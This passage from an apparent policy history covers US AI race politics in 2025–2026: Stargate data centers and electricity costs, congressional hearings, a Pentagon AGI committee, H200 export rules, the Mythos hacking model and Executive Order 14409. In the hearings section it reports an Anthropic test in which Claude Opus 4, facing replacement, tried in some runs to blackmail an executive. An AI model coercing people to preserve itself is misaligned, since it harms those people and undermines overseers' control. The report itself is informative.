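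Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* compared Genesis with the Moon program instead. Neither comparison fits very well, because both projects had a single goal and everyone would know when they had reached it, while Genesis has a list of problems that officials review every year. Genesis falls well short of a crash program to build AGI, though the two overlap somewhat, since agents that automate research might eventually automate AI research, and better chips would help every developer.

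### What companies had built by late 2026

The table compares the capacity OpenAI planned with the capacity that was operating. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and New York City's peak demand is about 11 GW. The capacities include cooling and other overhead, except for the Ohio figures, which may not all use the same measure.

| | Planned | Working |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate's total cost | $500 billion over four years | About $31 billion at Abilene, Texas |
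| Stargate's seven US sites | Over 9 GW by 2029 | About 1.2 GW at Abilene |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW by the end of 2028 | None in July 2026 |
| OpenAI's Ohio campus | 8 or 10 GW, starting with 4.25 GW | Lease announced in August 2026 |

The Abilene estimate comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, which uses satellite images, company statements and regulatory filings. Oracle said on September 10, 2026, that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts for computing equipment. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, for a total of 824 megawatts, excluding cooling. That is equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

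Nearly halfway through Stargate's four years, its main site accounted for about 6 percent of the promised spending. That figure understates the effort because it excludes what companies had already spent on unfinished sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* puts the eventual cost of the Shackelford site alone at $53 billion. In April, Epoch AI reported in *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) that all seven sites showed signs of development, and it thought there was enough time to finish by 2029. But Stargate appears to have fallen short of its promise to deploy $100 billion immediately. By the end of 2025, only two buildings at Abilene were working, and they had cost about $7.8 billion.

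The companies' announced totals are harder to use because such plans can change quickly. In September 2025, the totals were 7 GW of planned capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but dropped the idea in March 2026, and Microsoft took the extra capacity. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* describes the construction of the first Abilene buildings as the fastest Cleanview has measured. It also cites reports that problems with power and cooling equipment shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter.

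Reports differ on the size of the Ohio campus. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, puts it at 10 gigawatts. Lilly (2026), in *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*, puts it at 8 gigawatts and reports that Nvidia guaranteed the first phase and invested $1.5 billion in SB Energy. Trump's July order included loan guarantees among the support the government might provide, but in this deal the backing came from Nvidia, a chip company.

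Stargate is only part of the construction boom. By late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers around the world, with a total of 15.7 GW of power for computing equipment. Abilene ranked third in power, behind SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis and an Amazon site that Anthropic uses. American investment in data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice its earlier share. Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, which would require them to draw on savings or raise money elsewhere.

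Federal policy probably did little to bring about Stargate's first site, in Abilene, where workers began clearing land in May 2024, eight months before Trump announced the project. At least three of the seven sites were planned with their own gas power plants to avoid long waits for a grid connection. Easier federal permits may matter more for the sites that companies start next.

### Who pays for the electricity

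Data centers can raise other customers' bills if a utility builds power plants and lines to serve them and spreads the cost over everyone. The consultancy ICF estimated that growing electricity demand could raise monthly bills by 15 to 40 percent by 2030, according to Josh Boak of the Associated Press in *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026). People also object to data centers' use of land and water, and to the growing wealth of the technology companies. Boak describes the opposition as bipartisan. Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank has one of the smaller Stargate sites, banned future data centers, and residents opposed the site in Michigan.

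The industry has several replies. At least six of the Stargate sites will circulate cooling water in closed loops, which keeps it from evaporating. Data center companies also say their taxes support schools and reduce what homeowners owe. And a large new customer can make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents for each. If a data center buys another 2 billion and adds $150 million in costs, the average price should fall to about 9.6 cents.

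However, households may not receive the saving. Burgess (2026), in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?*, warns that some utilities set rates by combining updated costs with older, lower sales figures. In the example, this would raise the price to 11.5 cents.

Biden had made paying for power infrastructure a condition of leasing federal land. Trump removed the condition in July 2025, but returned to the same principle for data centers anywhere with the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it on March 4, 2026, agreeing to "build, bring, or buy" all the power their data centers needed and to pay for the lines and equipment that deliver it.

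In the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026), Trump said the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not increase household electricity costs. They cannot promise this, because a company that pays for a gas power plant still adds to the demand for gas, which can make gas more expensive for other utilities. Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* notes that the pledge is not a regulation, and Trump described it as "PR help". In July he extended it to nearly 200 more signers, including utilities, developers and governors. The White House said it now covered 80 percent of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

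The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which had a similar aim, by 417 votes to 3 on September 16, 2026. The margin suggests that few members thought the race with China was a reason to let households subsidize data centers. Howland (2026), in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, reported that analysts did not expect the Senate to pass the bill before the midterm elections and thought it would mostly reinforce the special rates that a growing number of states were already adopting for very large customers. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supported making the largest customers pay for grid upgrades but objected to singling out data centers, because a factory can impose the same costs.

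OpenAI was still trying to win people over in November. It wanted to call data centers "compute campuses" (Hale, *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, 2026). It also promised to pay the full cost of electricity and related infrastructure at future campuses that it both owned and operated (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). That wording seems to exclude the Ohio campus, which OpenAI leases, though the March pledge should still apply there.

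Boak gives the race argument against slowing construction, that the United States might lose its edge in AI to China. But in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This comparison doesn't measure China's total compute, but it suggests that the United States has time to settle who pays for the electricity.

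### Favors

The race also gives companies something to offer a president. S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025) said OpenAI was "taking full advantage of the current political publicity frenzy" by announcing Stargate on the second day of the administration. Trump, who also benefited, called the investment "a resounding declaration of confidence in America's potential", as Nover reported in *What Stargate means for Donald Trump, OpenAI, and Silicon Valley*, although work at the main site had begun under Biden.

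The best reply is that the companies were risking their own money. Although Altman had sought billions from the government in 2017, Stargate's founders announced a private investment, and a company doesn't put tens of billions of dollars into data centers just to please the White House. But this spending shows only that they expected strong demand for AI. They could expect that without believing in a race, and still cite one when asking for easier permits and weaker state laws.

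The terms of the two infrastructure orders strengthen the suspicion. Biden required officials to hold an open competition for federal sites, with published criteria, and to choose at least one group of smaller companies if a qualified group applied. Trump let any of four cabinet secretaries designate a project for special treatment. The Commerce Department also advises on which companies can use Interior and Energy land, and only the Pentagon has to lease its land competitively. Trump's terms give officials ample opportunity to favor particular companies, but they aren't evidence that any company has been favored.

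## Congress takes up the race and superintelligence, 2025 to 2026

In the congressional hearings of 2025, members of both parties assumed that the United States was in an AI race with China, but they disagreed about what winning would mean. For some it meant selling more technology abroad, for others protecting American values, and for a few building superintelligence first. They used the race to argue for solar power, light regulation, tighter chip controls and safety testing, sometimes at the same hearing.

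### Electricity and superintelligence

The House Oversight Committee's *America's AI Moonshot* (2025), a subcommittee hearing on April 1, was about data centers and their electricity. The title alludes to the race to the Moon, which had a clear finish line, but building infrastructure has no such endpoint. The witnesses included the president of a data center trade group, an energy analyst and an energy specialist from the consumer group Public Citizen, according to Nimitz Tech, a newsletter that summarizes hearings.

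The House Energy and Commerce Committee held its hearing *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025) eight days later. Its chairman, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, said he got the idea from hearing Eric Schmidt present *Genesis*, his book with Henry Kissinger, at the Library of Congress, and then reading it. Guthrie said the book gave him "a sense of mission", and he summed up its message as "the U.S. versus China, and who will win the war for AI". He thought the outcome was as important as the dollar's position as the world's reserve currency. That comparison suggests a lasting privilege rather than domination, and Guthrie did not mention AGI in his opening statement. He wanted plenty of energy and lighter regulation than Europe's.

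Schmidt, the first witness, told the committee that some people expected human-level intelligence within three or four years, and that the industry thought superintelligence could arrive within a decade. "It is crucial that America get there first," he said. He was more concerned about a Chinese superintelligence than about Taiwan, because it would change the balance of power in ways that nobody could predict or deal with.

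A month earlier, Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who also testified, had warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for superintelligence would invite sabotage and might end in loss of control. Neither man repeated this warning in his opening statement. Both wanted America to be first but opposed a crash program, and Schmidt told the committee only why the country should hurry.

The witnesses asked for quite different things:

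- **Schmidt** wanted energy of every kind, skilled immigrants, faster approval of power lines, and light regulation of cyber and biological threats. He thought data centers would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030.
- **Wang** wanted a national reserve of government data for AI, a single federal standard in place of state laws, and at least one program in every agency that used AI agents.
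- **Manish Bhatia**, of the memory chip company Micron, wanted Congress to extend and expand a tax credit for chip factories.
- **David Turk**, Biden's deputy energy secretary, wanted to keep the tax credits for clean power. He also wanted to require companies to test new models with the government's biological, chemical and nuclear experts, which was then voluntary.

Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat, used the race to criticize the administration. Trump's tariffs had raised the price of steel and chips, and Republicans were preparing to repeal energy credits. Pallone said it looked "as if they are purposely trying to lose that race to China".

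### Altman returns to the Senate

Sam Altman testified on May 8, 2025, at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Winning the AI Race*. Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman, said that the country leading in AI would shape the global order of this century, and that American dominance depended on innovation and adoption. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, said the race would go to the country "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", according to the transcript from Tech Policy Press. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, objected that this was "not just a sort of commercial race", and that the point was for American values to prevail. Two months later, David Sacks gave almost the same definition as Smith.

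In the first part of the hearing, only Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, came close to Bostrom's version. He joked about the Terminator, then said the scariest thing about AI was that a non-state actor could win and end up with more power than anyone else. Bostrom had also thought a private project might win. But Sheehy asked how to encourage investment in America, and Altman answered by talking about Stargate, permits and supply chains.

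Altman's written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), began with OpenAI's mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. He called AGI "a weakly defined term" and said it generally meant a system that could handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. When he spoke, he left the script and talked about learning to program in his attic in St. Louis. Smith, also testifying, said that the industry should "emphatically" be building machines that help people become better, not machines that are better than people.

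Altman had changed his position on regulation since 2023, when he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. Fortune called his new testimony "worlds away" from that earlier appearance. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to require government approval before companies could release AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He also thought the government's standards institute did not need to set AI standards, though the other three witnesses wanted it to.

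Altman's position had changed, but less than that one word suggests. Cruz had asked about a "heavy-handed" system, and Schatz pointed out that no Democrat on the committee was proposing one. When Schatz asked whether companies could regulate themselves, Altman said no. He said some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far as he learned more about how the world works. OpenAI was also a much larger business by then, with more to lose from delays.

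### Two races

Superintelligence got far more attention on June 25, at the House Select Committee on the CCP's hearing *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). John Moolenaar of Michigan, the chairman, called AI "the space race of the 21st century" and said the country was in a new Cold War. He meant that free countries should lead the technology, and he did not mention AGI. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting a rogue machine army and told members that this was a form of AGI. He said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", but gave no evidence. He also said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe, and that he was writing an AGI Safety Act to require such systems to follow human values and laws.

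Mark Beall, a co-author of the Gladstone report for the State Department who now worked for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told the committee that there were two races. One was the contest with China for commercial, military and diplomatic advantage. The other was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time", because people might lose control of such systems no matter who built them. He wanted America to win the first by protecting its technology and selling it abroad. For the second, he asked for a classified program to test whether people could lose control of models or use them as weapons. He also wanted narrow talks with China about guardrails if uncontrollable AI seemed imminent.

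This was a neat way to present the fifth claim, about loss of control, to a committee set up to confront China, because members could accept it without giving up that rivalry. The weakness is that the two races use the same chips, companies and models, so speeding up to win the first leaves less time to win the second. Beall answered that only relative speed matters in the race with China, so the United States could be more careful if it also slowed China down. Dario Amodei had told the Senate something similar in 2023.

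Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that winning the race to powerful AI was "necessary, but not sufficient", because developers also had to get safety right. He expected such systems by late 2026 or early 2027. He described an experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude Opus 4 model act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails implying that the company would soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, the model tried to blackmail the executive. Clark stressed that the situation was extreme and that other companies' models behaved similarly in tests. He asked for stronger export controls, federal money to test models for such behavior, and faster use of AI in government, especially by intelligence agencies.

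Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, stated the superintelligence version of the race most fully. He wanted the country to pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and said that "the first country to reach ASI [artificial superintelligence] will likely emerge as the superpower" of the century. He did not say when ASI would arrive or mention loss of control. When he asked Clark about the Manhattan Project, Clark said the comparison was partly wrong because private companies had developed the most advanced AI. But Clark agreed that the energy and computing power should be in the United States, and that the most powerful systems there would eventually need full government protection.

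Torres then used the argument to defend tax credits for solar and wind power. He said China had built more than 400 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, compared with a little over 50 in the United States, and asked whether it was wise to restrict the electricity supply during an arms race. The US-China commission had used a similar premise to ask for a national AGI program.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked about AI that conducts its own research and development, the mechanism behind Bostrom's fast takeoff, and what line the Chinese must not cross. Beall said the danger starts when a system can build its own successors, and Clark said nobody would want the next model designed by one that occasionally tries blackmail. Both answers apply to American systems as much as Chinese ones. Moran agreed that AI building its own successors was a critical red line and concluded that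 "we have to win this race".

Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked whether caution would make the country lose its lead. Clark compared safety to seat belts and airbags, which made people more willing to buy cars. The comparison holds for faults customers can see, but a company gains much less from preventing a rare disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Thomas Mahnken, a defense scholar, thought too much emphasis on safety would certainly slow America down, and suspected that China had "no parallel conversation" about AI's risks. He was wrong at least about scientists, since a dean at Tsinghua University had signed the 2023 extinction statement.

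Ro Khanna of California asked Clark whether outside testing should be mandatory for some high-risk uses. Clark said it was too early, and that government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year. In July 2023 Amodei had asked the Senate to make testing mandatory. By Clark's forecast, powerful AI was then at most about two years away, which left little time for a voluntary stage.

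### What members did with the premise

The hearing took place while Congress was deciding whether to stop states from regulating AI. On May 22 the House had passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. Abiri notes that the moratorium's supporters warned the country would otherwise lose the race to China. The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would give China a chance to "surge ahead", according to Transformer.

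Darin LaHood of Illinois asked the witnesses whether leaving states free to regulate AI would hold America back. Beall thought thousands of state bills would, but he wanted federal safeguards to accompany any federal override of state laws. Clark also preferred a federal framework, but said that without one, Congress should keep the option of acting through the states because time was short. Both accepted that the United States was in a race, but neither would endorse a moratorium on state AI laws without federal safeguards or a federal framework. Six days later, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

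The table covers the main proposals and what had become of them by the end of 2025.

| Proposal | How it would work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| State-law moratorium | States could not enforce most of their AI rules for ten years | Passed the House; the Senate removed it |
| SANDBOX Act (Cruz) | AI developers could ask for waivers from federal rules to test products | Not enacted |
| Chip Security Act | Advanced chips would have to report their location, and companies would have to tell the government about diverted chips | Not enacted |
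| GAIN AI Act (Banks) | American buyers would get the first chance to buy advanced chips that a company wanted to sell to China | In the Senate's defense bill, but not in the final act |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Developers could not release the most advanced models without taking part in federal testing | Not enacted |

Cruz's bill follows from the view that speed and adoption decide who wins the AI race. The White House science office would run the bill's waiver program, according to Tech Policy Press. Michael Kratsios, the office's director, discussed the bill with senators in September 2025.

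The two chip bills rest on the belief that computing power decides who wins the race. Beall cited an estimate that smugglers took 100,000 advanced AI chips, worth about $2 billion, into China in 2024. Checking a chip's location would make smuggling harder but wouldn't stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services, so Beall also wanted Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act. He thought open models were the hardest gap to close, because Chinese developers could download an American model and run it on chips they already had.

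A member of Congress could consistently support both the moratorium, to let American companies go faster, and the chip bills, to slow Chinese ones down. But the chip bills conflicted with the administration's view of the race as a competition for market share. If market share in China counts towards victory, the GAIN AI Act, which Nvidia and Sacks opposed, would make American companies turn away customers they are supposed to win.

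Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings on AI, introduced the AI Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would test advanced models for dangers including loss of control and use as weapons. A developer that released a model without taking part in the testing would pay a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order. That order had required companies to report the results of their own tests but not to take part in federal ones. The department would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, and these could include nationalization.

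Beall had asked for a similar program three months earlier, though the idea dated to at least 2023. The bill deals with dangers from American systems, so the case for it doesn't depend on a race. But the race is the obvious argument against it. Torres believed that the first country to reach superintelligence would set the rules for everyone else, and a member who shared that belief would worry about any test that delayed a release. Beall and Clark would reply that an accident could delay American companies far more, by provoking extreme overregulation. Beall thought this was how the country had lost access to nuclear energy.

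After the moratorium failed, Trump turned to lawsuits and funding conditions against state laws in Executive Order 14365.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

Congress put AGI into law in a little-noticed section of the annual defense authorization act. In July 2025, Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had helped run the Senate's AI forums in 2023, proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon in the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025). By December, House and Senate negotiators had given it a blander name, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, as reported in DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The provision became section 1535 of the act, which took effect on December 18 as Public Law 119-60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial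 Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

The members are very senior. The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the text, which gives them six jobs:

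1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that "approach or achieve" AGI.
2. Forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, from today's frontier models to chips modeled on the brain.
3. Assess how adversaries might use AI, including "any pursuit or development" of AGI.
4. Work out how advanced AI in military networks would affect commanders.
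5. Plan how to adopt it safely, including technical and other ways for people to override it.
6. Develop defenses against adversaries that use advanced AI, including AGI.

The secretary of defense had until April 1, 2026, to set up the committee, which must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary has to report the committee's findings to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish everything that isn't classified. The law doesn't require the committee to publish anything earlier, so its conclusions may not become public until then. Its authority ends on December 31, 2027.

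Section 1535 shows that Congress thought AGI plausible enough to have the military's leaders plan for it. It is weak evidence that Congress believed in a race to AGI, because the third job it assigns is to assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, which Krishnamoorthi had already stated as fact to his committee. Congress also left AGI undefined, so the officers will have to decide what they are forecasting. The law gives them no money to build AGI, and their work could equally support a crash program or a decision against one.

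Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, counted the section among five policy wins in the act. Lawfare noted that the act also has the National Security Agency write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign governments, a modest version of the security that Leopold Aschenbrenner had demanded.

### The argument in 2026

Kratsios returned to Congress on January 14, 2026, for a House hearing on carrying out the AI Action Plan. Democrats attacked the administration's efforts to stop American states and other countries from regulating AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Later in the year the select committee held another hearing on China and AI, with witnesses from the Brookings Institution, the Silverado Policy Accelerator and the America First Policy Institute. André Carson of Indiana, a Democrat who led the hearing with Moolenaar,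 said that the stakes "could not be higher" and warned of a future in which "Chinese AI models win". Carson was talking about whose models people would use, so members of both parties were describing the race as a competition for markets.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont challenged the premise more directly. On April 29 he held a 75-minute panel at the Capitol with American and Chinese AI researchers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The Chinese participants, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, joined online. Sanders said that rich and powerful people were building "a runaway train with no brakes". The panel argued that the United States, China and other AI powers should look for common ground on safety standards, technical protocols and disaster prevention, according to the newsletter Pekingnology. Zeng and Xue wanted the United Nations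 to have a role.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had attacked the event beforehand, accusing Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". In a post quoted by Responsible Statecraft, he added that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting another country set the world's standard. Marc Andreessen also criticized Sanders, and a *Washington Post* editorial called this kind of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. The head of the American Edge Project said that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, scientists from the two countries could do the same. He accepted that the countries were competing but said they should still cooperate to keep AI from threatening humanity, according to Semafor's *Sanders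 convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

The panel was worried about what AI systems might do. Bessent used the word "safety" for a different concern, which was who would write the rules. An American standard would help with the panel's problem only if it made developers keep control of their systems, which Bessent's post did not propose. Critics could reasonably fear that China would encourage American caution while continuing its own work. But a panel of scientists could not bind the United States to anything, and any real agreement would need ways to verify that both countries complied.

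Two weeks later Bessent was discussing AI guardrails with Chinese officials himself. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported from the Beijing summit that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead. This suggests he had objected mainly to who was talking to the Chinese and on what terms.

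In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*, Sanders welcomed the talks but wanted much more from them. He called for scientists to agree on red lines for dangerous behavior and for progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, which he compared to the arms control Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev. Sanders and Torres both took the power of superintelligence seriously, but Torres had wanted America to build it before China did, while Sanders wanted neither country to build it.

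Language in Washington was no milder after the talks. On June 23 Bessent said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called America "the superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the contest, according to an article that Senator Jim Banks's office posted.

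## January to August 2026: dangerous capabilities enter race policy

In January 2026 the Pentagon told its commanders that in military AI "speed wins". Five months later, President Trump signed an order that invited AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models before releasing them widely. Much of the change was due to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was extremely good at hacking.

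### The Pentagon's race

The Defense Department, which the administration also calls the Department of War, described the shift to AI-enabled warfare as a race in an AI strategy that Secretary Pete Hegseth issued on January 9 (Department of War, 2026). A note by the law firm Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), summarizes the strategy and two other memos from the same day as a "wartime-speed" agenda.

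Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. Within 180 days, contracts for AI services would have to allow "any lawful use", which would stop developers from imposing their own limits.

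He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" is ambiguous here. The sentence comes in a paragraph about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so he may have meant that offices should act before they all agree. In AI research, alignment means getting a system to do what people intend. That meaning is more likely in an AI strategy, and it fits the fact that he included testing and certification among the possible "blockers". If that is what he meant, Hegseth seems to have accepted that some systems wouldn't do what people intend.

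The public text names neither China nor AGI, though there is a classified annex. Hegseth expected the race to last "for the foreseeable future". The military was to stay ahead by adopting commercial AI faster than its adversaries. Slow adoption had also been Jake Sullivan's main worry in 2024.

### New terms for selling chips to China

Four days after Hegseth's memo, the Commerce Department carried out Trump's December decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials would judge applications to sell H200s and similar chips case by case instead of presuming that the answer was no. Exporters had to meet several conditions:

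- The sales could not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers.
- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could total no more than half of what American customers had received. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to customers in the United States, it could sell up to 500,000 to China.
- An independent American laboratory had to check the chips' performance.
- Buyers had to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

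The priority for American buyers resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Congress had left out of its defense act a month earlier. Officials said the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". That is a much weaker goal than Sullivan's in 2022, which was to keep the largest possible lead. Someone who expected AI to reach a decisive threshold within a few years would be unlikely to accept parity with China. In practice, though, the cap and the continued ban on Nvidia's best chips would preserve a larger lead than the stated goal requires.

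Hunnicutt (2026) reported for Reuters that by mid-May the government had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but none had received any. Trump said China had chosen not to buy them because it wanted to develop its own.

### A model that could hack

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 but did not release it to the public. The company said AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws, as reported in Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Bloomberg's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026). Anthropic briefed the government and gave roughly 50 organizations access so they could repair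 their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June.

Most earlier warnings about AI had relied on forecasts. This time officials had a list of flaws to fix before other developers built similar models, and they could see the urgency without believing in AGI or loss of control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The Treasury then worked with the 11 largest banks on repairs, Lawder reported.

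By early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The White House was considering an executive order that would have executives and officials design an oversight process for new models, possibly including a formal government review. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to have the power to block them. The White House was also preparing guidance to let agencies use Anthropic's newest models, even though the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" two months earlier. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

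The White House's cyber office was also discussing Pentagon-led safety tests for AI used by federal, state and local governments. One source told Axios that this plan predated Mythos (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). Many of the ideas had already appeared in Biden's 2023 order. Economic officials worried about delaying new products, while national security officials worried about a major cyberattack.

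### The order Trump postponed

On May 21, about three hours before Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity, the White House called off the signing. Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. He also said the order "could have been a blocker" (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

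David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks reportedly argued that a voluntary review could become a licensing system in practice, which would slow American developers and give China the lead (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026). But the leaked draft expressly stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing. A source gave Axios a simpler explanation, that Trump "just hates regulation" and the order was "just something doomers wanted".

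The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, conceded that this was a real drawback and that voluntary programs can become mandatory. How much it would have hurt the country depends on whether the race is for market share or for AGI. A company can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one, so a review reduces its sales more than it slows its progress towards AGI. That matters a good deal to someone who measures victory by market share, as Sacks did, but less in a race to AGI, unless companies need the revenue to pay for the next model.

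Trump's coalition was divided over the order. Bessent reportedly wanted it signed, and a few days earlier Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had asked for mandatory testing. Frazier and Rozenshtein thought cancelling such a mild measure would make a panicked response more likely after a serious attack. The argument about China delayed the order by 12 days.

### Executive Order 14409

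Trump signed the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on June 2 without a ceremony. He opened the order by crediting America's lead in AI to its industry's talent and to his refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". In the next paragraph he wrote that advanced AI makes the country stronger but creates "new national security considerations". He reconciled the two by promising to work with companies so that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly", an approach that responds to dangerous AI by getting better AI to defenders quickly.

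Section 2 tells agencies to protect themselves. Most of its deadlines are 30 days:

- The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems must make cyber defense a priority.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency must issue binding directives for civilian agencies. It must also make it easier for state and local governments and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate.
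- The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse, with companies that volunteer, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.
- Budget officials must look for grant money for AI that detects flaws. The government's personnel office has 60 days to expand the hiring of security specialists.

Section 3, which deals with AI developers, gives agencies 60 days to create a classified test and design a voluntary program. The test measures models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Through the program, developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose "trusted partners" who get it early.

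Breaking Defense (2026) and O'Brien both described the 30 days as a period before public release. In the text, however, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. If those partners then need time to repair their software, the public could wait considerably longer. Nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing or approval.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 is mostly standard legal language, but it makes the whole order depend on money Congress has already provided.

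The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the program could fail if major developers decline to take part, if the NSA sets the threshold so that few models qualify, or if the review is too short to find problems. The Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next budget. Collecting sensitive model details in government systems would also give hackers a reason to attack those systems.

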